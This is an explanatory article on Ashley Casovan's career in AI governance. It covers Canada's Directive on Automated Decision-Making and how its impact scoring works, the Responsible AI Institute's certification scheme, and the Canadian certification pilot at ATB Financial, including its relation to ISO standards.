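# Ashley Casovan on responsible AI certification and practical AI governance

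## Casovan's career in government and Canada's rules for automated decisions

Ashley Casovan is a Canadian specialist in AI governance, which covers the policies, roles, checks and records an organisation uses to decide how people may build and use AI, and to answer for the results. Casovan led the work on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive), a set of federal rules from 2019 for departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. Public bodies in other countries have since drawn on it. Casovan later worked on a certificate for AI systems, and then on a qualification for the people who oversee them.

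Casovan's career began with digital government projects at the City of Edmonton, in Alberta. According to the IAPP, the professional association that now employs Casovan, local wariness of government led Casovan to take an interest in openness and in how the state handles data. Casovan then joined the federal government as Director of Data and Digital at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, describes this post as the start of Casovan's work on AI policy. After the Directive, Casovan served as executive director of the Responsible AI Institute (the Institute), a member-funded non-profit formerly called AI Global, until October 2023. That month Casovan became the first managing director of the IAPP's AI Governance Center.

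Casovan seems to have led a team that drafted the Directive. IAPP's staff profile, *Ashley Casovan*, credits Casovan with leading the development of "the world's first national government policy for responsible AI", a description that comes from Casovan's own employer. The Vector Institute also gives Casovan the leading role, but calls the result the first set of rules for how the public service uses AI. Both sources are biographical notes, and the published Directive names no drafters. Casovan describes it as something "we drafted".

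### Four things that can be checked

In standards work, conformity assessment means checking whether a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Certification is a formal statement that the requirements are met, usually made by an independent body after an audit. Accreditation is a national body's confirmation that certifiers are competent and impartial.

What the assessor examines also matters. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, an assessor could examine one use of AI (this software scoring this bank's mortgage applicants), an AI system (the software itself, whoever buys it), an organisation (how the bank manages all its AI) or a person (whether the bank's head of AI governance knows the job). A pass on one is weak evidence about the others, because a well-managed bank can still buy a bad model, and a good model can do damage in a setting where nobody tested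 it. The Directive covers individual uses of AI, the Institute designed its certificate for AI systems, and the IAPP certifies people.

Nor does the Directive certify anything. A department assesses its own project and publishes the answers.

### Which decisions the Directive covers

The change log of an early draft of the Directive, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* (2018), shows that on 6 June 2018 the drafters added annexes that scaled the requirements to a system's impact. The Directive is still organised around that idea. On 15 June the drafters loosened the duty to explain decisions at the two highest impact levels by changing "all the variables" to "variables". The final version took effect in April 2019.

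Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions, and a system falls under the rules only if it meets them all:

- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments for this purpose.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect a person's or a business's legal rights, privileges or interests.
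- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, which includes a small pilot if the output affects real clients.

Whether a system is in scope usually depends on the third and fourth conditions. Software that summarises an applicant's file for an officer is in scope, even though the officer makes the decision, and so is a tool that screens résumés for a government job. A program that turns away anyone under 18 because a regulation requires it is out of scope, since applying that rule takes no judgment. Spam filters and chatbots that point people to government websites are also out of scope. Scope doesn't depend on the type of technology, such as whether a system uses handwritten rules or a neural network.

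The guide also explains that the rules apply to each use of a system rather than to the software. If a department uses an existing system for a new group of clients, or hands it to another department for a different service, it must treat the system as new and bring it into compliance.

The Directive does not cover several large bodies. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, and the Canadian Armed Forces are exempt because they are not a "department" under the relevant law. The Directive also does not apply to national security systems, although the Secretariat asks departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

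### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

The requirements for a project depend on its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). The department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match what it built. It must publish the final version.

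The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up the answers to 65 questions about risk to give a raw impact score, and the answers to 41 questions about safeguards to give a separate mitigation score. The last column below shows an invented case in which a department wants software that reads applications for a home-repair grant and recommends approval or refusal.

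| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 45 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **50** |

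The department first checks the mitigation score and deducts 15% from the raw impact score if mitigation reaches 80% of its maximum. The grant software's mitigation score is 50 out of 77, or about 65%, so its raw impact score stays at 92. The department then divides 92 by the maximum of 169, which gives about 54%. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% upwards, so the grant software is at Level III.

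Suppose the team now consults more widely, tests its data for bias and adds an audit trail. On a new AIA, the project gets a mitigation score of 62, which is 80.5% of the maximum. The deduction takes 13.8 points off the raw score, leaving 78.2, or about 46%, which lowers the project to Level II.

The deduction is all or nothing, so 61 mitigation points would earn no reduction and 62 earn the full 15%. The deduction lowers a project's level only if its raw score is slightly above a boundary. A Level III project with a raw score much above 59% stays at Level III however good its safeguards are.

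Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, where ignorance earns no credit, but on the risk questions it gives a team that knows little about its system's effects a lower impact score than a team that has looked into them. The second AIA, done before launch, should catch some of this if the team has learned the answers by then.

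### What each level requires

The table gives the main duties that vary by level in the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
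| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain also increases with the level. At Level I, the department need only publish a general account of how the system works and what usually drives its results. At Levels III and IV, it must give anyone it refuses a benefit or service a plain-language explanation with the decision, covering the system's role, the data it used and the main factors behind the outcome.

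Other duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test data and models for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

Twelve points of mitigation move the grant software from Level III to Level II, which is a large step. At Level III, an officer must make the final decision on every application, and the deputy head must approve the system. At Level II, the software could refuse an applicant with no officer involved. The change is defensible because the safeguards are real and peer review is still required, but the points can come from any of the mitigation questions, including ones unrelated to whether a machine should refuse people.

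Requiring a human decision is not a complete safeguard, because an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends still satisfies the rule on human involvement. The third official review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective.

### Reviews and revisions

The original Directive required a review every six months. That proved unworkable. As Bitar and colleagues explain, the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and at almost any moment the small team in charge was reviewing the rules when it could have been helping departments to apply them. Stephen Burt, the government's chief data officer, is blunter in GRIP's *Transcript*, a podcast interview from a compliance publication: the six-month cycle "was bananas". Outsiders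 had a different complaint. Ana Brandusescu told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on 

According to testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, the internal reviews were not reaching the public. The record shows that one review due the year before had still not appeared at the time.

The third review led to the largest early revision. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) moved the reviews to a two-year cycle and, from 25 April 2023, extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Until then the Directive had protected the public but not public servants, which became awkward when the press reported that the government had used automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. Departments also had to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch, whereas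 the earlier text had set no clear deadline for either.

The fourth review ran from 2024 to the summer of 2025. When it began, the AIA had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It now has 65 and 41, about a quarter more in total. Much of the new material concerns human rights, disability and consultation with the people a system affects. The Secretariat also proposed requiring notice to clients at Level I and sign-off by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. The 2023 text required neither.

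### Compliance and criticism

There is little evidence that departments follow the rules. They had published a total of five AIAs by the time of the third review. Bitar and colleagues offer three reasons: the Directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and many institutions may not have known about the rules. The first two would matter less over time. The third is more worrying because a department that doesn't know about the Directive leaves no record that it failed to comply.

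The government's public AI Register, a newer source, gives some sense of scale. It opened with 409 systems from 42 organisations, which Burt concedes in the GRIP interview is an undercount. About 39% were in production. The Register cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate because it includes many tools that play no part in administrative decisions. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for the third review had asked for such a register, along with stronger oversight and better AIAs.

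Enforcement is weak by design. Non-compliance can lead to anything from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but at the time of the third review the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the Directive. In *Directive*, a legal article that uses the Canadian rules as its example, Mabkhout argues that instruments of this type are not truly legally binding, whereas the Secretariat classes them as mandatory. The two positions are compatible if "mandatory" describes what officials owe to the Treasury Board, though such obligations do little for an applicant whom an automated system has wrongly refused.

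The most persistent objection to the AIA is that departments assess their own projects. The official responsible for the assessment also runs the program that would use the software. Peer review is the main outside check, but the department selects the reviewers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Projects that departments score at Level I need no peer review, so errors that lower the score are less likely to be found.

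The government has heard this and has mostly put it off. Its summary of the consultations, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), gives the replies point by point:

- **Compliance reports.** The Secretariat had proposed that departments send it a signed confirmation of compliance, and that it publish a yearly summary. It dropped both ideas, on the grounds that the chief information officer has no power to monitor compliance and that published summaries would not improve it. It promised guidance and revised reporting requirements.
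- **Independent oversight.** Some participants wanted an outside regulator. The Secretariat made no change and left the matter for a broader policy update.
- **Excluded bodies.** There was general support for covering Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The exclusion stayed, to protect their independence.
- **Banned uses.** Participants agreed that some uses of AI should be off limits and disagreed about which. The Secretariat said it would look at matching the European Union's list.

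Of the 50 institutions that commented, 29 were federal bodies and eight were civil society groups, so most of the advice on how strict the rules should be came from inside the government. The reply on compliance is also hard to reconcile with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own current guidance, a 2026 page on the AIA that makes the chief information officer's staff responsible for "overseeing departmental compliance". The consultation summary lists an evaluation of the AIA's scoring as later work, so no test of the 80% threshold has been published yet.

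Casovan told the IAPP in the autumn of 2023 that the policy was still sound and could be a useful framework for other countries. But Casovan also said that the drafters had not seen tools like ChatGPT, and that generative AI brings different harms that call for different safeguards. The Directive's scope supports both points. It covers generative AI when an officer relies on a machine-written summary of a client's file, but not when a public servant uses the same tool for research or to draft a document. The government covered those other uses in a separate guide in 2023. Burt expects the fifth review of the Directive to be more fundamental than any before it, because generative tools have greatly expanded what departments do with AI.

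## Designing a certificate for AI systems, 2019 to 2022

Casovan became executive director of AI Global, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, in August 2019, a few months after the Directive took effect. The organisation's accounts of its founding differ, but none of the three cited here lists Casovan as a founder. When it announced the appointment, AI Global (2019) credited its founding in 2017 to the University of Texas, the insurer USAA and CognitiveScale, an Austin company that sold AI software. An earlier press release from AI Global (2018) also listed the Saxena Foundation and Lucid AI as founding members. By 2023 AI Global had become the Responsible AI Institute, which moved the founding date back to 2016 and called its chairman, Manoj Saxena, the founder (Responsible AI Institute, 2023).

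AI Global's main project in 2018 was an online marketplace for AI components. By the time Casovan arrived, it was building governance tools and already planned a certification mark called the Responsible AI Check. Casovan ran the organisation while it worked out what a system would have to do to earn the mark.

### The case for certification

By 2020 governments, companies and non-profits had published many statements of principle about AI. In an announcement by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, Casovan called such non-binding principles "simply not enough given the scope, scale, and complexity of these tools". In the slides for a June 2021 talk, *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice*, Casovan noted that AI Global had mapped over 90 standards, policies and frameworks, and that people building AI found it hard to know which advice to follow. Companies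 claimed that their systems were ethical, but consumers still didn't trust them.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues make an economic version of this argument in *AI Certification* (2021). The seller of an AI system knows much more about it than the buyer does. Outsiders can detect some qualities only by looking at many cases. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan cannot tell from one refusal whether the bank's software treats women worse than men, but someone with thousands of the bank's decisions could. Cihon and colleagues call these "credence" attributes. Their "Potemkin" attributes are qualities that no outsider can observe at all, such as whether the developers tested the software properly before release. A certifier can collect the loan decisions and ask for the test records, then tell buyers the result. This also gives developers a reason to do careful work, because they get credit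 for it.

On this account, certification can fail because a certified system does not meet the criteria, or because the criteria do little good. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified firms tended to have the required practices and that firms with those practices tended to perform better. These are correlations, and well-run firms may simply be more likely to apply. There was almost no evidence about certification for AI. Malta had opened a voluntary certification scheme for AI systems in the summer of 2020, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021.

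### From the Trust Index to the 2021 beta

In December 2020, AI Global, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the World Economic Forum launched a working group on certification, which Casovan chaired, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist*. They planned to spend 12 to 18 months defining the requirements, designing a framework that a national accreditation body could validate, writing another for independent auditors, and then trying the result on real systems. The working group also produced a separate report in 2024.

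AI Global already had a questionnaire to build on, the Responsible AI Trust Index. It covered accountability, bias and fairness, data quality, explainability, and robustness (whether a system copes with unusual conditions). Casovan's 2021 slides describe two uses of it. A medical laboratory with software for colon cancer screening began testing its data for bias and accuracy for the first time, and set up monitoring for problems such as delays that affected one ethnic group. An insurer with software for sorting claims added activity logs and a plan for outages, but kept its explanation of the system private, except for audits, and limited its bias testing so as to collect less personal information. The slides list these choices alongside the improvements, which is reasonable for a design aid that helps a team think through trade-offs. But a certificate needs a pass mark, so someone has to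 decide whether limited bias testing is acceptable.

CognitiveScale used almost the same name, the AI Trust Index, for a single score that its commercial software, Certifai, gave to AI models. According to CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* page, the score was a weighted average of four measurements: robustness, fairness, explainability and performance. CognitiveScale's index is an automated test and the other is a set of questions for people, but the two have a shared history. CognitiveScale said that AI Global had developed the index in collaboration with it and others, while AIwire (2019) reported that CognitiveScale had developed it with AI Global.

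In 2021 AI Global launched a beta version of its certification and renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute. It based the beta on the OECD's five AI principles and said that more than 200 experts had helped. The companies that designed and piloted it included American Express, the health insurer Anthem, Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY) and CognitiveScale. In a survey cited in Casovan's slides, 22 of 80 responses came from organisations that wanted their products certified and 24 from organisations that wanted to become certification partners. Respondents were probably already interested in certification, so the survey is weak evidence of demand in the wider market.

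### What the 2022 scheme covered

The Institute published the details in June 2022. *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) contains the rules, and *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022) covers the reasoning and sources, including Canada's Directive. The Institute had reviewed laws, standards and guidance from 18 countries and the European Union, and tested a first version of the program on three organisations in different industries, which asked to remain anonymous.

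The certificate applied to one AI system in one use. A company that displayed the logo on its website had to add a disclaimer that its other systems were not certified. The Institute's partnerships director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, compared this to green building certification in an interview with the Cybersecurity Law Report (2023), saying that the certifier looks at a specific building and not at the real estate company.

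The scheme had 89 scored questions, grouped into six dimensions and 20 subdimensions:

| Dimension | Subdimensions |
|---|---|
| System Operations | Scope and function; human in the loop; model fit for purpose; data relevance and representativeness; data quality |
| Explainability and Interpretability | Communication about the outcome; notification; recourse; understanding the system's decisions |
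| Accountability | Organisational governance; team governance |
| Consumer Protection | Transparency to users and data subjects; harm to individuals; protections |
| Bias and Fairness | Bias impacts; bias training; bias testing |
| Robustness | Data drift (a system getting worse as the world changes); acceptance testing; contingency planning |

The Institute adjusted the questions, scores and required documents for each use. It started with lending, debt collection, procurement, human resources, access to health care and skin imaging.

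An applicant would meet four types of question:

- **Screening questions** check that the company can supply the required documents. If it can't, the auditor does not assess the system.
- **Filtering questions** ask what type of system it is and which industry uses it, so that the auditor can leave out questions that don't apply.
- **Assessment questions** are the scored ones, and they decide whether the system passes.
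- **Bonus questions** reward work beyond what the Institute reasonably expects. These points count only after a system has passed, so they might raise its level but cannot rescue a failure.

The Institute released eight of the 89 assessment questions, in the version for human resources, in its *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022). One is, "Who provides and modifies the AI system?" An internal team earns 5 points if it can modify the system and 3 if it cannot, while an outside supplier earns 3 if it can and 0 if it cannot. The Institute reasons that whoever uses a system should be able to correct its errors quickly. An employer who buys hiring software that nobody can alter therefore gets no points on this question, even if the software works well.

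One question under Bias and Fairness is whether someone on the team has expertise in employment discrimination. "Yes" earns 3 points and "no" earns 0, and the evidence is a profile of that person's education, training or experience. Every question also has an "Other" box, where the company can write its own answer, which the auditor scores using judgment.

A few questions let the company tick several answers. One lists five ways of responding to errors, such as notifying users or taking the system offline, and gives 5 points for each. The Institute did not explain in the sample how to combine these points. If the auditor adds them, this question is worth up to 25 points, five times as many as the question about whether the company has reviewed its model's risks. If the auditor caps the total at 5, a company can get full marks for only notifying users.

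### Scores and levels

The possible scores are 0 ("Needs Improvement"), 1 ("Satisfactory"), 3 ("Good") and 5 ("Excellent"), although the maximum for some questions is 3. The auditor adds up the scores in each dimension and divides the total by the points available in that dimension. A system must reach 50% in every dimension to pass. If it does, its overall percentage determines its certification level: Certified from 50%, Silver from 60%, Gold from 70% and Platinum from 80%.

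Take an invented system that screens job applicants:

| Dimension | Available | Earned | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Operations | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Explainability and Interpretability | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Accountability | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Consumer Protection | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Bias and Fairness | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Robustness | 40 | 31 | 77.5% |
| **Total** | **280** | **194** | **69.3%** |

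The system's overall score of 69.3% would normally earn Silver, but it gets no certificate because its bias score, 24 out of 50, is below the floor. One more point on bias would bring the total to 195 out of 280, or 69.6%, and earn Silver. A second point anywhere would bring it to exactly 70% and earn Gold, the second-highest level.

The floor addresses a weakness of the Directive's questionnaire, where mitigation points can come from any of the safeguards, relevant or not. With the floor, a company cannot make up for poor work on bias with good work on robustness. But the floor applies only to whole dimensions. Bias testing is one of three subdimensions under Bias and Fairness, so a company that did no bias testing could still pass if it earned half the dimension's points from training and expertise. The floor also stays at 50% for the higher levels, so the invented system could earn Platinum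 with 25 out of 50 on bias if it scored about 87% on everything else.

The labels on the scores are misleading. If every question is worth five points, a system rated "Satisfactory" throughout scores 20% and fails badly, while one rated "Good" throughout scores 60% and earns Silver. The second score would be higher if some questions had a maximum of 3, because "Good" would earn full marks on those. The scheme is stricter than the word "Satisfactory" implies, which is a strength, but customers would have trouble guessing what a Silver logo means.

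### Keeping, losing and disputing a certificate

The Institute expected an audit to take up to 90 days after the company handed over its documents. A certified company had to repeat the process every year, usually with the same audit firm, and the new score replaced the old one. The guidebook did not require a company to return to the auditor sooner if it retrained or replaced its model. This is a significant gap for software that can change in a week, and Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for similar reasons.

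A company could lose the certificate in two main ways. If it failed the yearly audit, the Institute would suspend the certificate for at least six months. The Institute would also suspend the certificate if a government regulator established a clear link between the system and illegal or harmful activity. The company could not change auditors during a suspension, which stopped it from looking for a more lenient one. If a company used the logo without having passed, the Institute would first ask it privately to stop, then ask publicly.

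Only the company could dispute a result. It took the dispute first to the audit firm that had given the score. The firm had 120 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the company won automatically, so an auditor who wanted to please a client could do so by delaying. Unresolved disputes went to the Institute, which reviewed the same documents and made the final decision. The guidebook has no procedure for people whom a certified system has harmed. A job applicant who suspected discrimination would have had to persuade a regulator first.

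### What a good score proves

Most of the published questions are about what a company has done, such as whether it reviewed the risks, told people how it uses their data and put someone with relevant expertise on the team. None of the eight sets a maximum error rate or a limit on how far a system's results may differ between men and women. A question about extreme scenarios gives 3 points if a third party has tried to attack the system, with no mention of whether the attack succeeded. Some of the other 81 questions may be stricter, since the Data Quality subdimension is supposed to cover accuracy. Based on the sample, though, a hiring system could score well and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

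A British government blog post, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), credits aviation certification with requirements that state a measurable outcome and let the company choose the method. By contrast, the Institute's sample questions mostly specify the method rather than a measurable outcome.

Cihon and colleagues advise assessors to gather their own evidence, because applicants can mislead them. The Institute instead trained its auditors to score answers using documents that the applicant submitted. An auditor who reads a report on a bias test learns that the report exists, and perhaps that it looks competent. Rerunning the test would provide much stronger evidence, but the guidebook does not require it.

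The Institute's approach can be defended. Cihon and colleagues found that methods for verifying fairness, explainability and safety were still under development, and they suggested that certificates rely on lasting matters of governance while technical criteria matured. Questions about process can also cover things that outside testing can't, such as whether anyone considered the risks before launch. The Institute called its method a "maturity assessment", which seems about right, because a high score is decent evidence that a company has been careful. But the scores don't support one of the benefits to consumers listed in the white paper, the comfort that their "rights, privacy, and civil liberties are protected".

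### Independence

The Institute presented itself as independent, and in some respects it was, since it did not audit anyone, but it depended on industry for money. Lefaivre Škopac told the Cybersecurity Law Report that members funded the Institute, which at the time had no grants or government money. It had 18 corporate members in 2023. Some membership packages included an assessment with advice on what to improve, so the Institute sold help in preparing for the certification it had designed.

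Companies with an interest in the outcome helped write the questions too. An American Express employee co-chaired the lending group, and an employee of Workday, which sells human resources software, co-chaired the human resources group. The founder of CognitiveScale sat on the Institute's governing board in 2022 under Saxena, who had been CognitiveScale's chairman according to Xconomy's *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use*. EY helped design and pilot the beta, had an executive on the advisory board, and later assessed the lending system in the scheme's Canadian trial at ATB Financial. Some of this is hard to avoid, because few people outside these companies know how the systems work.

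The procedure for changing the questions is harder to defend. The Institute would try a new question on a company's system without telling the company, then ask the company what it thought. If the reaction was negative, the Institute would drop or rework the question. Companies are likely to dislike questions that expose their weaknesses, so the procedure could make the test easier over time.

Applicants also chose and paid their auditors, as is normal in certification and financial auditing. The risk in both is that a strict auditor loses clients. The Institute trained and approved the auditors and settled final disputes. Cihon and colleagues had warned of moral hazard in a planned Danish scheme where one body, dependent on certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits. The Institute avoided the worst of this hazard by leaving audits to other firms,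 but it kept control of most other parts of the process.

It offered three safeguards in reply. The first was a council that had to approve changes to the scheme, made up of the executive director and 10 to 15 people from industry, academia and civil society. The white paper describes what appears to be the same body as working at "arm's length" under Craig Shank, a former vice-president of standards at Microsoft. But Casovan was a member, so the council was not fully separate from the people whose work it checked. It was also supposed to approve changes every six months, the interval that had proved unworkable for reviews of the Directive.

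The second safeguard was the use of outside auditors. This protects against the Institute favouring its own members, but less so against auditors favouring their clients. The third, national accreditation, was potentially the strongest, because an accreditation body has no stake in whether a particular bank passes. The Standards Council of Canada was reviewing the lending version in June 2022, and the Institute planned a joint review with the American and British bodies after that. Until those reviews were finished, the scheme's independence depended mainly on the Institute's own rules.

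## The Canadian trial, standards and regulation, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 the Institute and the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, announced a trial of AI certification. In the press release, Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022), Casovan promised that organisations would get "clear guidance" on responsible AI practices. The Council was to share the results with its counterparts abroad, including ANSI in the United States and UKAS in Britain. Another post, Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot with Standards Council of Canada*, describes the scheme as already based on a "harmonized review" with ANSI and UKAS, although in June 2022 the Institute was still planning a joint review.

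In April 2023, the Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that EY was using the Institute's scheme to assess automated lending at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The Council seemed likely to approve the scheme by that summer. EY and other accredited firms could then license it and certify lenders.

The trial turned out differently. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report*, published in September 2024, describes two separate assessments of ATB. EY assessed how the bank managed its AI, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management. The Institute applied its own scheme to a single AI system that recommended conversation topics to bank staff and was not used for lending. The report records no approval of the scheme.

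### EY's assessment of the bank

ATB first completed the AIA, the Canadian government's scored questionnaire. EY then turned the draft standard's requirements into a list of specific controls and documents, and compared the bank's existing practices with it. After completing the assessment against the draft, the bank filled in the AIA again, and its mitigation score was higher. The Council's report does not give the size of the increase, but it refers readers to a fuller report available on request.

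The Council saw in this a "potential link" between certification and a better ability to identify and reduce AI risks. The cautious wording is justified because ATB was only one firm, and no comparison bank completed the AIA twice without working towards the standard in between. ATB might have improved anyway, or its staff might have become better at answering the questions. EY also helped the bank to comply, which the Council notes a certifier would not normally do.

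The choice of measure is also a problem, because both the standard and the AIA's mitigation questions reward documented safeguards, so a firm that follows the standard should score better almost automatically. A bank that writes a new monitoring plan could gain points whether or not the plan ever catches an error. To find out whether certification reduces harm, the Council would have had to follow several firms, with and without the standard, and count outcomes such as wrongful refusals or customer complaints.

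The practical lessons are more convincing because they come from people who tried to do the work. EY and ATB had the most trouble establishing that the bank knew about all the AI models it was using. Models can come from suppliers, open-source software, or teams outside the usual technical groups, and some are built into ordinary business software. Knowing about all of them matters a great deal for a management certificate, because a company can't manage models it doesn't know it has.

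The participants reported several other difficulties:

- **Definitions.** EY and ATB were unsure how to interpret words such as "organization" and "bias". They passed this on through the Canadian committee that follows the international work, but the comments did not make it into the final standard.
- **Evidence.** ATB could not always tell which of the listed documents were required and which were optional.
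- **Suppliers.** The bank could not be sure that the companies selling it AI had developed it responsibly, even with its own rules for vendor models.
- **Uneven maturity.** An organisation may manage older kinds of AI well and generative AI badly, and it was unclear how an auditor should treat that.
- **Professional rules.** Accounting firms must follow their profession's code of conduct, which may get in the way of an ISO assessment.

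One change outlasted the trial. ATB made the AI impact assessment a required practice.

### The Institute's assessment of a recommender

*Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the Responsible AI Institute's own account, describes the pilot on Next Best Conversation, a system that suggested to ATB's customer service staff what to raise with a customer. The Institute first adapted its questions to this use. ATB sent in answers and documents, and the Institute's staff asked for more where they needed it. Fairly AI, a company that sells compliance software, helped test controls that required extra expertise. The Institute then scored the evidence and gave the system a "provisional" certification.

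The Institute removed or changed only about five of the roughly 100 questions, according to the Standards Council of Canada. Some requirements didn't apply to a recommender, and the required scores, which depended on risk, were adjusted for a "low-risk, low agency" system. Yet ATB had picked this system partly because it affected customers directly and was prone to ethical and reputational risks. Both descriptions could be fair, but whoever sets the risk level has a lot of influence over the result before scoring starts.

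The provisional certificate is weak evidence about the system. The Institute wrote and adapted the questions, scored the answers and awarded the certificate to one of its own members. The Council notes that the Institute could not coach ATB during the trial, but ATB had built up its responsible AI practice with the Institute's support, by the Institute's own account. The trial also had no formal auditor, and the Council suggests in its report using trained assessors next time. That is forgivable in a test of draft questions, but it means the trial did not test the outside audits that were supposed to make the scheme independent.

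No record has turned up of any national body accrediting the scheme, or of any system receiving a full certificate under it.

By 2026 the Institute was promoting other offerings in news items on its website, including badges and a new TrustX Assurance Lab. The software company Blackbaud earned badges for its generative, machine learning and agentic AI. The lab tests whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, stay within set boundaries. This sounds closer to measuring behaviour than the 2022 questions were.

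### Certifying organisations and certifying systems

The Council said its next step would be a full accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, including training for assessors. Its report includes no similar plan for the Institute's scheme. One likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 is an agreed international standard, while the Council said international standards and guidance for assessing AI systems were still lacking.

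ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against it, including what their auditors must know. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. Product certification has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Who checks |
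|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that develops or uses AI | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A body that certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | A national accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | A body that certifies products, which may include AI systems | A national accreditation body |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited firm gives a bank's customers some reason to believe that the bank assesses its AI systems and assigns people to look after them. The certificate does not cover the quality of any individual system, which the Institute had set out to certify. ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover it either, because it improves only the auditing of organisations.

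Outside the trial, Casovan was co-chair of the Council's AI and data standards collaborative in December 2023. The Council's 2024 report lists Casovan, as the Institute's former executive director, among the trial's main contributors. Canadian experts proposed ISO/IEC 42001 in 2020, but neither that report nor Casovan's own account credits Casovan with drafting it.

The working group the Institute had helped launch in 2020 addressed the same division in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). Casovan contributed to it, and Craig Shank was by then the chair. The group found that people often mistake management certificates for product certificates, and doubted that a management certificate would satisfy laws that require checks on specific high-risk systems. It proposed joint certification of both the organisation and the system. The Canadian trial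 had put the two assessments side by side, and ATB had found it hard to tell their requirements apart.

The report makes four recommendations:

1. **Governments should set the objectives.** A standard can say how to manage decisions without saying whether the aim is safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought that only governments had the democratic authority to choose, and that they needed to hire people who understand both AI and certification.
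2. **Large buyers should create demand.** Governments could require certification for high-risk uses or favour certified systems when they buy AI. Even informal notice of a requirement a year or two away could persuade certifiers to invest.
3. **Everyone involved should build the foundations.** These include a first set of international documents, joint certification, and clear statements about which frameworks suit conformity assessment. Companies were already using guidance documents as if they were audit criteria, which most were not written to be.
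4. **The field should then move quickly.** The group wanted researchers to have access to confidential data, a shared model of who is responsible for what in the supply chain, and research into problems such as systems that change after certification.

The first recommendation is the strongest, because an auditor can't decide on society's behalf how much error is acceptable in a hiring tool. The case for the second is less clear, because some of the contributors worked for firms that would gain from the demand. Two came from EY, the auditor in the Canadian trial, and another from Armilla AI, whose warranties for AI systems the report calls a "powerful complement" to certification. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but the report has almost no evidence that certified AI systems do less harm, and a government should have that evidence before it makes certificates compulsory.

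### Casovan on Canada's proposed AI law

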